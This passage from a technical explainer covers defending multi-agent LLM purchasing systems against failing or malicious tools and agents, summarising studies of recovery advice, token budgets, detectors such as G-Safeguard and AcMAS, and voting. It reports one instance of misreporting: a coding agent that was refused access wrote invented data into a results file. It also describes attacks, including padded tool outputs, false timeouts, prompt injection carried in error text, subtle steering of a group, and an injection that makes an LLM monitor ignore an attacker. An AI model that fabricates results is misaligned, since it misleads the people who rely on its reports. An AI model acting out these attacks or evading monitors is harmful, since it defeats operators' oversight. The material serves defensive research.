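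A person can take over when the software can't establish what happened or has run out of safe options. The handover should separate completed actions from those whose outcome is unknown. A buyer who reads "Freight booked, payment status unknown, price lock expires at 5 p.m." would know to call the bank before paying again, while "Order failed" could lead the buyer to place the whole order a second time.

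### How the delivery of an error changes the response

An accurate error message helps only if the agent responds to it sensibly. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models to see whether the response depends on where the error appears in the conversation. They compared several ways of delivering a short note that told the agent to retry, correct the call or stop. One method replaced the failed call with the note, while another kept the failed call and added the note in a new user message.

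The difference was very large for Llama 3.3 70B. After an error that no retry could fix, it stopped calling tools 95% of the time without a note, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed in a new message. Stronger wording didn't solve the problem for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which called a tool again in all 60 trials despite an instruction not to. It stopped in 59 of 60 trials when a new user message followed the failed call. Excluding these two models, the two ways of delivering the note performed almost equally well on average.

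The researchers then built the new-message version into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's 24 tasks. One better decision may not change the final state of a long task.

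In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without them, it wrote a results file containing invented data in 2 of 6 runs with one model and 3 of 6 with another.

The engine must infer the type of error, mainly from the text the tool returns. It attached the right note to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and the wrong one to 3.9%. A program that was given the exact fault did 16.8 to 18.5 points better than the engine, though it also delivered its advice differently.

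A malicious tool could exploit this guesswork. If the tax plugin described a permanent refusal as a temporary fault, the engine would tell the agent that a retry should succeed. The note also copies the tool's error text into a user message, where a prompt injection might carry more weight than in a tool result. The experiments used ordinary errors, so they don't show how well either attack would work. It would be safer to base the advice on what the host has observed, such as the number of failed attempts.

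### Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues combine several of these controls in a system that limits how many tokens an attacker can waste. It takes decisions about progress and spending away from the agent and gives them to the host:

1. Before the task starts, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks. The graph specifies which tools each subtask may use and which subtasks must finish first. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't add new ones.
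2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
3. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway. For a model call, the gateway reserves the most tokens it could use, sends the request, and records the actual use. It releases a result only after checking it.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host looks for the result in the business's own records. If the result is there, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask. A tool's claim of success doesn't count.
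5. If a subtask runs out of tokens, gets stuck or meets a temporary fault, the host freezes it. It may allow another attempt from a recovery pool, which in the tests held 10% of the task's tokens and allowed three attempts in total. Nothing refills the pool.

The next subtask receives a short summary instead of the full conversation, so a padded tool output doesn't stay in the agent's context for the rest of the task.

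With the settings from the tests, the budget B for a subtask is

B = 1.02 × max(D, q),

rounded up. D is a high estimate of what the subtask needs, based on ordinary runs, and q is the most its first model call could use. The host also sets a total for the task. Every token in that total is either spent, reserved for a call in progress, or unspent in one of the accounts, so the agent can't exceed the total by moving work between subtasks.

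Suppose a single subtask covers both tax calls in the pump order, with D = 40,000 and q = 25,000, and the total is 400,000 tokens. The subtask gets 40,800 tokens, and the recovery pool holds 40,000. A tax plugin that padded its replies could make the agent use at most 80,800 tokens on tax. If the agent used them all, the pool would be empty when the freight agent failed an hour later.

### Results on ordinary and attacked tasks

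The tests used 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, and compared the system with an agent that had the same graph but none of the other controls. Without an attack, the system succeeded at least as often as the other agent and used about as many tokens. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both succeeded on 76% of tasks, and the system used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system succeeded on 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

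The benefit under attack depended heavily on the method. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen, which normally used about 179,000 tokens per task:

| Attack | Tokens without the system | Tokens with it | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large blocks of text that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Fell by 3 points |
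| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The system is useful against a single huge output, cutting token use by 76.9%, but it saved only 5.1% against false timeouts. It saved 22.5% of tokens in the first attack, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one, so the defense would have helped an attacker who wanted to stop work.

Across all strengths of the three attacks, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it. With strict budgets alone, the attacker could have stopped most of the work.

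### Whether the host and its records can be trusted

Chen and colleagues assume that no attacker can compromise the host or gateway. The assumption is reasonable for a malicious tax service on another company's machines but much weaker for a plugin that runs on the manufacturer's own machine. The altered releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, for example, ran code inside the kind of program that would enforce the budgets. For the assumption to hold for plugins, the operator would need to run them separately, without access to the host's files and credentials.

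They also assume that the host can verify completion from trustworthy records. In a simulated shop or airline, the host can read the true state directly. The pump order is harder:

| Result to verify | Independent record | Can the manufacturer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank's record of the transaction | Yes, perhaps after a delay |
| Price | Signed contract, if there is one | Sometimes |
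| Tax | Official rates or a second tax service | Usually, with extra work |
| Freight booking | Often only the freight company's own system | Not until the truck arrives |

The freight company's record shows that its system contains a booking, but not that a truck will come. The company's agent could also create the booking, wait for the host to issue a certificate, and then cancel. A certificate remains valid even if the underlying records change, so the host would have to check the booking again before paying.

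The false timeouts in the tests were simpler than the payment example. The test software blocked each affected call before it reached the tool, so none of the actions had succeeded despite the reported timeout. The recovery rules cover actions that did succeed, since the host must establish what happened before it repeats an action, but the attack results don't show how well the rules work in that case.

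A fixed graph is also better suited to work whose steps are known in advance. A manufacturer can list the steps in a routine purchase, but not every step of an open-ended search for a new supplier.

### Choosing the right recovery

A fixed rule such as "retry three times" treats every fault alike. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes an orchestrator that matches its response to the fault. When a tool call times out, it retries after a delay or switches tools. It repairs badly formed arguments, refreshes stale data, and compares contradictory results with another source. If it detects a loop, it returns to a saved point or hands over to a person.

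They injected seven kinds of fault into 100 simulated tasks and raised the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0% to 50%. Their orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs overall, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning the whole task. At the two highest fault rates, the orchestrator succeeded in 97.3% of runs and simple retries in 86.7%.

More recovery attempts narrowed the gap between the orchestrator and simple retries. With one attempt, the orchestrator succeeded in 94% of runs and simple retries in 85.3%. With five, the rates were 100% and 99.2%. Choosing the right response therefore matters most when the agent can make only a few attempts.

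Among runs with a fault, the orchestrator did worst when a tool was unavailable (75.3%) and best when data was stale or contradictory (100%). This is almost the reverse of Mazumder and Lia's results, in which agents struggled most with quiet faults. The results probably differ because Babu and Agrawal's main test gave the orchestrator a detectable signal for each fault, so it tested how well the orchestrator responded to faults more than how well it detected them. Each retry also had a new chance of avoiding the fault, whereas an attacker could make every attempt fail.

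Their test with a live model doesn't settle the matter, because simple retries, replanning and the new orchestrator all completed every task.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a code-hosting platform. Agents had to read files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. The full test checked both the final state and whether the agent had taken the required steps. Of 1,879 runs with known results, 318 would have passed a check of the final state alone but failed the full test, mostly because the agent had skipped required reading and verification.

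The main experiment compared specific recovery advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn. Advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1, though missing results make the last two inconclusive. All 20 cases in which advice hurt GPT-4o mini involved rate limits that lasted one or five seconds. In these cases, the agents gave up without calling another tool. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, but Gupta could not determine which part of the message caused the agents to give up.

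In a separate experiment with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the neutral reminder did better than the advice in 17 cases and worse in none. A revised version of the advice, which also told the agent which actions had gone through, raised GPT-4o mini's correct final states from 142 to at least 161 out of 192. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed nearly all the recoverable cases without it.

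For a short rate limit, the operator may not need to advise the model. In another of Gupta's experiments, one automatic retry raised GPT-4o mini's full successes from 21 to 46 of 48, the same number as with the neutral reminder. The two studies support putting simple retries in ordinary software and testing any advice to the model before relying on it. Neither study tested an attacker who adapts to the recovery policy.

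### Tight limits and loose limits

An attacker can use a tight token limit to force a shutdown and a loose one to waste resources. Suppose a subtask normally uses u tokens and has a limit of L. An attacker can waste up to L − u tokens while still letting the subtask finish, and must waste roughly that many to stop it.

If the tax subtask normally uses 30,000 tokens and its limit is 40,800, an attacker can stop it with 10,800 extra tokens. If the limit is 300,000, the attacker has to waste 270,000 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens, that waste would cost the manufacturer at most $0.81, which is trivial compared with leaving a plant without pumps on Friday. A company with thousands of small orders a day may prefer the tighter limit and let some orders fail.

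Timeouts involve the same choice. A malicious service can cause a failure under a 30-second limit by taking 31 seconds to respond, but raising the limit to ten minutes lets it hold up each call for almost ten minutes.

The operator can be stricter about some actions than others. The purchasing agent could have a generous token budget and still need a buyer's approval for any second payment. It could also authorise the payment before booking the freight, so that a forced stop doesn't leave the manufacturer with a truck booked for pumps it hasn't bought.

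Giving each of the four outside services its own recovery pool would stop the tax plugin from using tokens that the freight booking might need. But dividing the manufacturer's 40,000-token pool equally would give each service 10,000 tokens, less than half of what the first model call in the tax subtask could require.

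## Defences that work across a group of agents

The recovery controls described so far help one agent cope with one failing service at a time. A group of agents can also compare answers and notice unusual patterns in each other's messages. They can cut off a member they suspect and give its work to another. Each of these defences has drawbacks even when nobody attacks.

| Defence | Input | Decision rule | Action | Main cost |
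|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | A message and the sender's credentials | Do they match the claimed sender? | Reject the message | Managing keys |
| Signed identity | An agent card and a public key | Is the signature valid, and does the key belong to an approved company? | Refuse to send work | Approving each company |
| Restricted topology | The links the workflow needs | Is this link on the list? | Block the message | Fewer ways around a failed member |
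| Graph detection | All messages, with senders and recipients | Is a member's risk score too high? | Block its messages | Honest members cut off by mistake |
| Reputation score | A record of past work | Has the score fallen too low? | Give the member less work | Slow reaction to sudden changes |
| Isolation and reassignment | An alarm and the unfinished work | Is failure likely enough to justify a replacement? | Move the work to another member | Duplicated work |
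| Voting | Several answers to one question | Which answer has the most votes? | Use that answer | One model run per voter |
| Byzantine agreement | Messages exchanged over several rounds | A fixed rule that every honest member follows | Adopt one common value | Extra members and messages |

### Authenticated messages and signed identities

Message authentication makes it harder for an attacker to send messages in the freight company's name. Under A2A, production systems must encrypt their connections, and a server must authenticate every request. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that the caller check the server's certificate.

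Encryption of this kind protects one connection at a time. If a broker relays messages between two companies, it can read and change them before passing them on. The recipient can detect changes if the sender signs each message together with the task number and a sequence number. It rejects any message with a bad signature or a sequence number it has already seen, so nobody can reuse last month's booking confirmation. A2A's card signatures don't cover these messages.

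To check a signed card, the client does the following:

1. It removes the signature and certain default values from the card, then puts the rest into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It gets the signer's public key, either from an address in the signature or from its own store of trusted keys.
3. It checks the signature against the key, and rejects the card if the check fails or the key has expired or been revoked.

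A signature protects the client only if the key comes from a source the client trusts. An impostor could copy the freight company's card, change the address for bookings, sign the altered card with a new key and link to that key. A client that accepted any linked key would find the signature valid. The manufacturer can avoid this by getting the freight company's key when the two sign their contract. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises developers to verify the signature first, then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The protocol has no standard registry to help with that decision.

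A valid signature also doesn't show that everyone received the same card. According to its *card signing* documentation, the AG2 agent framework can rewrite a card for each request and sign the new version. A company might use this to show extra services to existing customers, but a dishonest one could make different signed promises to different buyers.

### Limiting who can talk to whom

The operator can list the links a workflow needs and block all others. In the pump order, the freight agent needs to contact the purchasing agent but not the tax plugin.

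*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) measured how often malicious members steered a group to a chosen wrong answer. The groups ran Llama 3.1 8B and answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Topology | Final answers steered by the attacker | First round in which detection became unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of possible links | 16% | 3 |
| Chain | 18% | 3 |
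| Star | 22% | 2 |
| Random, 90% of possible links | 41% | 1 |
| Fully connected | 48% | 1 |

The last column helps explain the difference. In a dense group, honest members soon repeat the attacker's claims, so their messages start to resemble the attacker's. The result supports limiting links, but the groups were all answering questions together, and companies that each do one part of an order have less reason to repeat what the others say.

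Having fewer links between agents also leaves fewer alternative routes when a message is lost. A reasonable compromise is to keep a second path but restrict what it can carry. For example, the freight company could send the booking number and delivery date straight to the manufacturer's warehouse, in fixed fields with no free text. The warehouse could then notice a missing booking, and a contagious message could not spread through this path.

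### How G-Safeguard detects a malicious member

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat the group as a graph in which agents are points and messages are the lines between them. After each round of discussion, their system does the following:

1. It converts each agent's messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages.
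3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. The system removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others no longer receive their messages in the next round.

The researchers trained the detector on labelled conversations between agents running GPT-4o-mini, then tested it on groups with five different models. The attacks used malicious instructions, false tool results and false memories. The main measure was the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers, so it included ordinary mistakes.

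One of the largest improvements came when DeepSeek-V3 agents connected in a star answered common-sense questions. About 25% of their answers were wrong before they talked to each other. After three rounds, 74% were wrong without the defence and 29% with it. The defence therefore kept the error rate close to its starting level, which is about as much as blocking bad messages can be expected to do.

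It also worked on groups much larger than the eight-agent groups it was trained on. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of bad answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku and false tool results, the share was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies, rising from 21% to 29% in the chain. This may be because the defence blocked honest agents whose messages would have helped the others.

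Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard can't prevent the first compromise. It learns from messages that agents have already sent, so some agents may have accepted false information before it acts.

### Successors to G-Safeguard

Later systems try to fix particular weaknesses in this procedure. BlindGuard (2025) learns without labelled examples of attacks. GUARDIAN (2025) follows how a conversation changes over time. According to *SAIGuard* (2026), XG-Guard (2025) marks the words that led to an alarm. This could help a person decide whether an accusation is fair. *SAIGuard* simulates communication between agents to act before harm spreads.

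Two other systems focus on what to do after detecting an attack. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attackers from honest agents they have misled, and tries to block the attackers and restore the misled agents. *PropGuard* (2026) uses an inspector agent to trace how harmful information moved between members, then tries to repair the damage while preserving useful work. Distinguishing attackers from misled agents is important in a group of specialists. If the freight agent misleads the only agent that can calculate tax, blocking both would stop the order.

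Monitoring can also focus on the most important agents. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, describes a defence called M-Guard that ranks agents by the importance of their role and their position in the group. A supervisory agent then checks the highest-ranked agents more often. This saves work, but an attacker who knows the ranking has a reason to start with a low-ranked agent.

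### What happens when malicious messages look ordinary

Detection is easiest when attackers sound different from everyone else. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically why a detector that does well on such attackers can miss subtler ones. Suppose it gives each embedding a score and accepts any score of zero or more. If every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, then the detector must accept every message within a distance of

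γ/L

from an honest one. Training on obvious attacks can produce a large γ, which leaves more room for malicious messages that resemble honest ones.

They then tested this with one obvious attack and three subtler ones. The table gives the accuracy of the group's majority answer with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
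| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual change of position | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Short instruction in an otherwise honest message | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Encouraging disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

GUARDIAN did worse than no defence against all three subtle attacks, and G-Safeguard did worse against one. Results varied by model and task. On maths problems with Qwen3-4B, for example, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy under the subtle attacks from 80.6% to 89.3%.

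The last column shows the researchers' own method, which uses the probabilities a model assigned to its words to measure its confidence. The system then blocks low-confidence messages or tells other agents to give them less weight. The method did best in this comparison, but confidence quickly became less useful for identifying attackers unless the system blocked doubtful messages early. Without early blocking, a measure of that usefulness in the subtle attacks fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third.

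Tests of this kind are still unusual. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 attack studies with public materials. Most of the evidence came from single agents, and few of the studies tested defences against attackers who adapt to them.

### False alarms in groups without rounds

G-Safeguard checks agents at the end of each round, but many real groups don't have rounds. In the pump order, for example, each agent acts when it receives a request. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors in groups with and without rounds. They used five sets of tasks, with attacks through prompts, tools or memory.

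| Detector | Arrangement | Attackers caught | Honest agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 78% to 82% | 20% to 26% |
| G-Safeguard | No rounds | 49% to 55% | 45% to 50% |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 59% to 63% | 30% to 35% |
| BlindGuard | No rounds | 37% to 42% | 52% to 56% |
| AcMAS | Rounds | 93% to 95% | 4% to 6% |
| AcMAS | No rounds | 92% to 94% | 5% to 7% |

When agents did not work in regular rounds, G-Safeguard flagged honest agents almost as often as attackers, so its alarms were nearly useless. BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than attackers. Results for both systems varied widely between runs, and the researchers were comparing them with their own system, AcMAS. Still, the sharp drop in G-Safeguard's performance is plausible, because it learns from regular rounds.

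AcMAS doesn't read messages. It takes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing a reply, and compares them with an average from normal runs. If h is the agent's activation vector and μ is the normal average, AcMAS flags the agent when

1 − cos(h, μ) > 0.12,

where cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It then adjusts the activations towards the average and has the model write the reply again. Detection added about 0.2% to the time the model took, and each correction added 12.4%. The method needs direct access to the model, so a buyer can't use it on another company's agent. Xu and colleagues also leave open how well it would resist an attacker who gradually shifts what counts as normal.

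A false alarm rate that sounds tolerable for one agent can be serious for a group. Suppose the group has one attacker and five honest members, and the detector wrongly flags each honest member 20% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that all five stay connected is

0.8^5, or about 33%.

At a false alarm rate of 45%, only about 5% of groups would be untouched by false alarms. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt the agents' work just by making the operator nervous enough to switch the detector on. In practice, false alarms may cluster in a few runs, which would leave more groups untouched but damage others more.

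### Cutting off a member and reassigning its work

Isolation should be more than a block on messages. If the manufacturer suspects the freight agent, it can proceed as follows:

1. Stop acting on the agent's messages, but keep them as evidence.
2. List the work it has finished, the work it hasn't, and anything whose status is unknown.
3. Withdraw its credentials for this task. Ghumare recommends separate secrets for each set of task notifications, which would let the manufacturer cut off one task without disconnecting others.
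4. Ask the freight company to cancel the booking. A2A has a standard request for this, but a malicious agent could falsely report that it has complied.
5. Give the unfinished work to an approved replacement.

These steps assume that a replacement exists. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, five specialised agents answered questions that required several steps of research. Isolating the agents that G-Safeguard flagged reduced the share of tasks that reached a final answer, right or wrong, from 96% to 68%. The share with a correct answer was presumably lower still.

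False alarms were only part of the reason. The researchers repeated the test with AcMAS and changed only its response to an alarm. Detection was equally accurate in both cases, but AcMAS completed 98% of tasks when it corrected flagged agents and 68% when it isolated them. This is good evidence that isolation can disrupt work even when the detector is right.

An operator who can't correct an agent's internal state can still limit the damage. The operator can quarantine a single suspicious message and ask for it again in a fixed format, or set each isolation to expire so that a false alarm doesn't remove an honest company permanently. If an agent has no substitute, a person should confirm the decision to isolate it first. These measures follow from the test results, but Xu and colleagues did not try them.

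### Reputation scores

A reputation score summarises a member's past work. Suppose the manufacturer updates the freight agent's score after each job with the formula

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × result,

where the result is 1 for a good job and 0 for a bad one. An agent with a perfect record drops to 0.9 after one failure, and takes five failures in a row to fall below 0.6. If the manufacturer stops using agents at that point, an attacker could behave well on cheap deliveries and then sabotage five urgent ones.

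Weighting the latest job more heavily would catch this sooner, but it would also penalise an honest company for one broken-down truck. Separate scores for routine and urgent work are probably better, because then an agent can't earn trust for an $80,000 order by delivering envelopes.

Reputation scores also depend on reliable identities and reports. A company with a poor score could return under a new name, and a rival could submit false complaints. The manufacturer can reduce both problems by tying scores to the signing keys of approved companies and counting only outcomes in its own records.

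Attacks that take months to develop seem under-studied. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and how quickly the threat appeared. Only 9 of 144 classifications covered threats that build up across sessions or lie hidden in the model and that affect groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact count is less reliable than the general pattern.

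### Voting and shared sources

Voting works well when members make different mistakes. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five are wrong:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64%
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.03%

The total is about 5.8%, so the vote removes more than two-thirds of the errors. The price is five model runs instead of one.

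Now suppose all five agents look up the answer in one source that is wrong 20% of the time, and each repeats what it finds. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, and four of the five model runs have bought nothing. Even partial sharing does a lot of damage:

| Agents that share one source | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8% |
| Two | 10.4% |
| Three or more | 20% |

If three of five voting agents share a source, an attacker who controls that source can make the majority wrong every time, however careful the other two agents are.

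A malicious voter is less powerful but still harmful. If one of the five always votes for the wrong answer and the others remain independent, the majority is wrong 18% of the time. With two malicious voters, it is wrong 49% of the time.

When agents vote, the operator should count independent sources rather than agents. Five agents that get the price of a pump from the supplier's API count as one source. An agent that uses the API and another that reads the signed contract count as two, although two votes can reveal a disagreement but not resolve it. Agents with different sources may still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model.

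### Byzantine agreement

An ordinary vote relies on each member telling everyone the same thing. A member with a Byzantine fault might promise the purchasing agent delivery on Friday and the warehouse agent delivery on Monday. Byzantine agreement procedures let the honest members settle on one value even when a member does this. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave the problem its name in 1982.

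In the version where one member announces a value, the procedure guarantees that all honest members adopt the same value, which is the announced one if the announcer is honest. Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so it needs at least four to tolerate one. This holds even when messages arrive within a known time.

Three aren't enough for one fault because an honest member may be unable to tell who lied. Suppose the freight agent tells the purchasing agent "Friday", and the warehouse agent reports that it was told "Monday". Either of them could be lying:

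- If the warehouse agent is lying, the purchasing agent must accept Friday, because the freight agent is honest.
- If the freight agent is lying, the warehouse agent faces the same puzzle in reverse. By the same rule it would accept Monday, so the two honest agents would disagree.

A fourth participant, such as the plant's scheduling agent, solves the problem. The freight agent announces a day to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each then takes the majority of its three values. If the warehouse agent falsely reports hearing "Monday", the purchasing and scheduling agents each still have two votes for Friday. If the freight agent lies, the other three are honest and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision. They need a default in case all three values differ. The exchange takes nine messages, compared with three for a simple announcement.

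Signatures reduce the number of participants needed to tolerate faults. If the freight agent must sign its announcement, the warehouse agent can't invent one that says "Monday". Two conflicting signed announcements prove that someone with the freight company's key made both. Three participants can then tolerate one fault, provided messages arrive within a known time. Without that time limit, the minimum returns to 3f + 1 participants for f faults.

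Agents can agree on an answer that is false. All four could follow the procedure correctly and settle on Friday even though the freight company has no truck. The procedure guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same decision, and none of them can check whether a truck is available. The guarantee also holds only if the number of faulty agents stays within a limit. A prompt injection that works on one agent may work on every agent with the same model, so a group designed to tolerate one faulty agent could have three.

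### When the defences stop the work

If a vote requires an answer from every member, one silent member can block it. A group of 3f + 1 members, of which at most f are faulty, can avoid this by continuing after 2f + 1 replies. With four members and one fault, the group would wait for three replies, at least two of which come from honest members.

However, the group may leave out an honest member that is merely slow. If messages can take any length of time and even one member may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group will ever reach a decision. Real systems therefore need time limits, but an attacker can still slow them by replying just before each limit expires. A group can reduce the delay by voting only on decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, the purchasing agent could get a freight quote without a vote but require a vote before paying.

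A monitor or orchestrator can also become a single point of failure. An attacker who floods the monitor with traffic can halt the whole group if the agents are set to stop without it, or remove their protection if they are set to continue. The operator can set this rule separately for each type of action, for example by allowing price lookups during an outage but holding payments for a person to review.

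A monitor that uses a language model, such as *PropGuard*'s inspector, is also vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads the attacker's messages. An injected instruction could make it ignore an attacker or accuse an honest member. Ordinary code can limit the harm by capping how many members the monitor may isolate in an hour. A second monitor helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons, so a second copy of the same model on the same network connection adds little. The experiments by Wang, Zhang and Xu and their colleagues put the attackers among the group's members, so they are not evidence of how well a monitor withstands a direct attack.

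### The freight company's agent

The manufacturer can see the freight agent's card, its messages and eventually the trucks it sends. It can't inspect the agent's model, which rules out AcMAS. The confidence-based method is also unsuitable, because the manufacturer would have to rely on probabilities that the freight company supplied. Graph detection has little data to use, since the manufacturer doesn't see messages between the freight company and its subcontractors, and no other member is answering the same question.

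Some of the simpler defences still work. The manufacturer can check the card against the key it received with the contract, limit the agent to messages about this booking, and approve a second carrier in advance. A vote can help judge whether $900 is a fair price, because other carriers can quote independently, but it can't establish whether the truck is booked, because every agent would have to ask the same freight company.

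The remaining decision is when to switch carriers. Suppose a missed Friday deadline would cost the plant $20,000, and a second truck costs $900 and would certainly arrive. If q is the probability that the first truck won't come, a second truck is worth booking when

q × $20,000 > $900, or q > 4.5%.

Suppose also that 1% of bookings with this company fail. If a warning sign appears in a share d of failing bookings and a share a of good ones, then the chance of failure once the sign appears is

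q = 0.01d / (0.01d + 0.99a).

The table applies the formula to the two detectors' results on common-sense questions without rounds, and to a missed deadline for confirming the driver. A compromised agent counts as a failed booking, and the rates for the missed deadline are assumed.

| Warning sign | Appears in failing bookings (d) | Appears in good bookings (a) | Chance of failure (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
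| G-Safeguard alarm | 55% | 45% | 1.2% |
| AcMAS alarm | 94% | 5% | 16% |
| No driver confirmed by Wednesday | 90% | 5% | 15% |

The missed deadline would justify a second truck, but the G-Safeguard alarm wouldn't. On these assumptions, the missed deadline is nearly as informative as a detector that needs access to the model. A malicious agent could send a false confirmation on Wednesday, so the manufacturer should also ask the supplier's loading dock whether a truck has collected the pumps. It should ask early enough for the second carrier to reach the plant by Friday.
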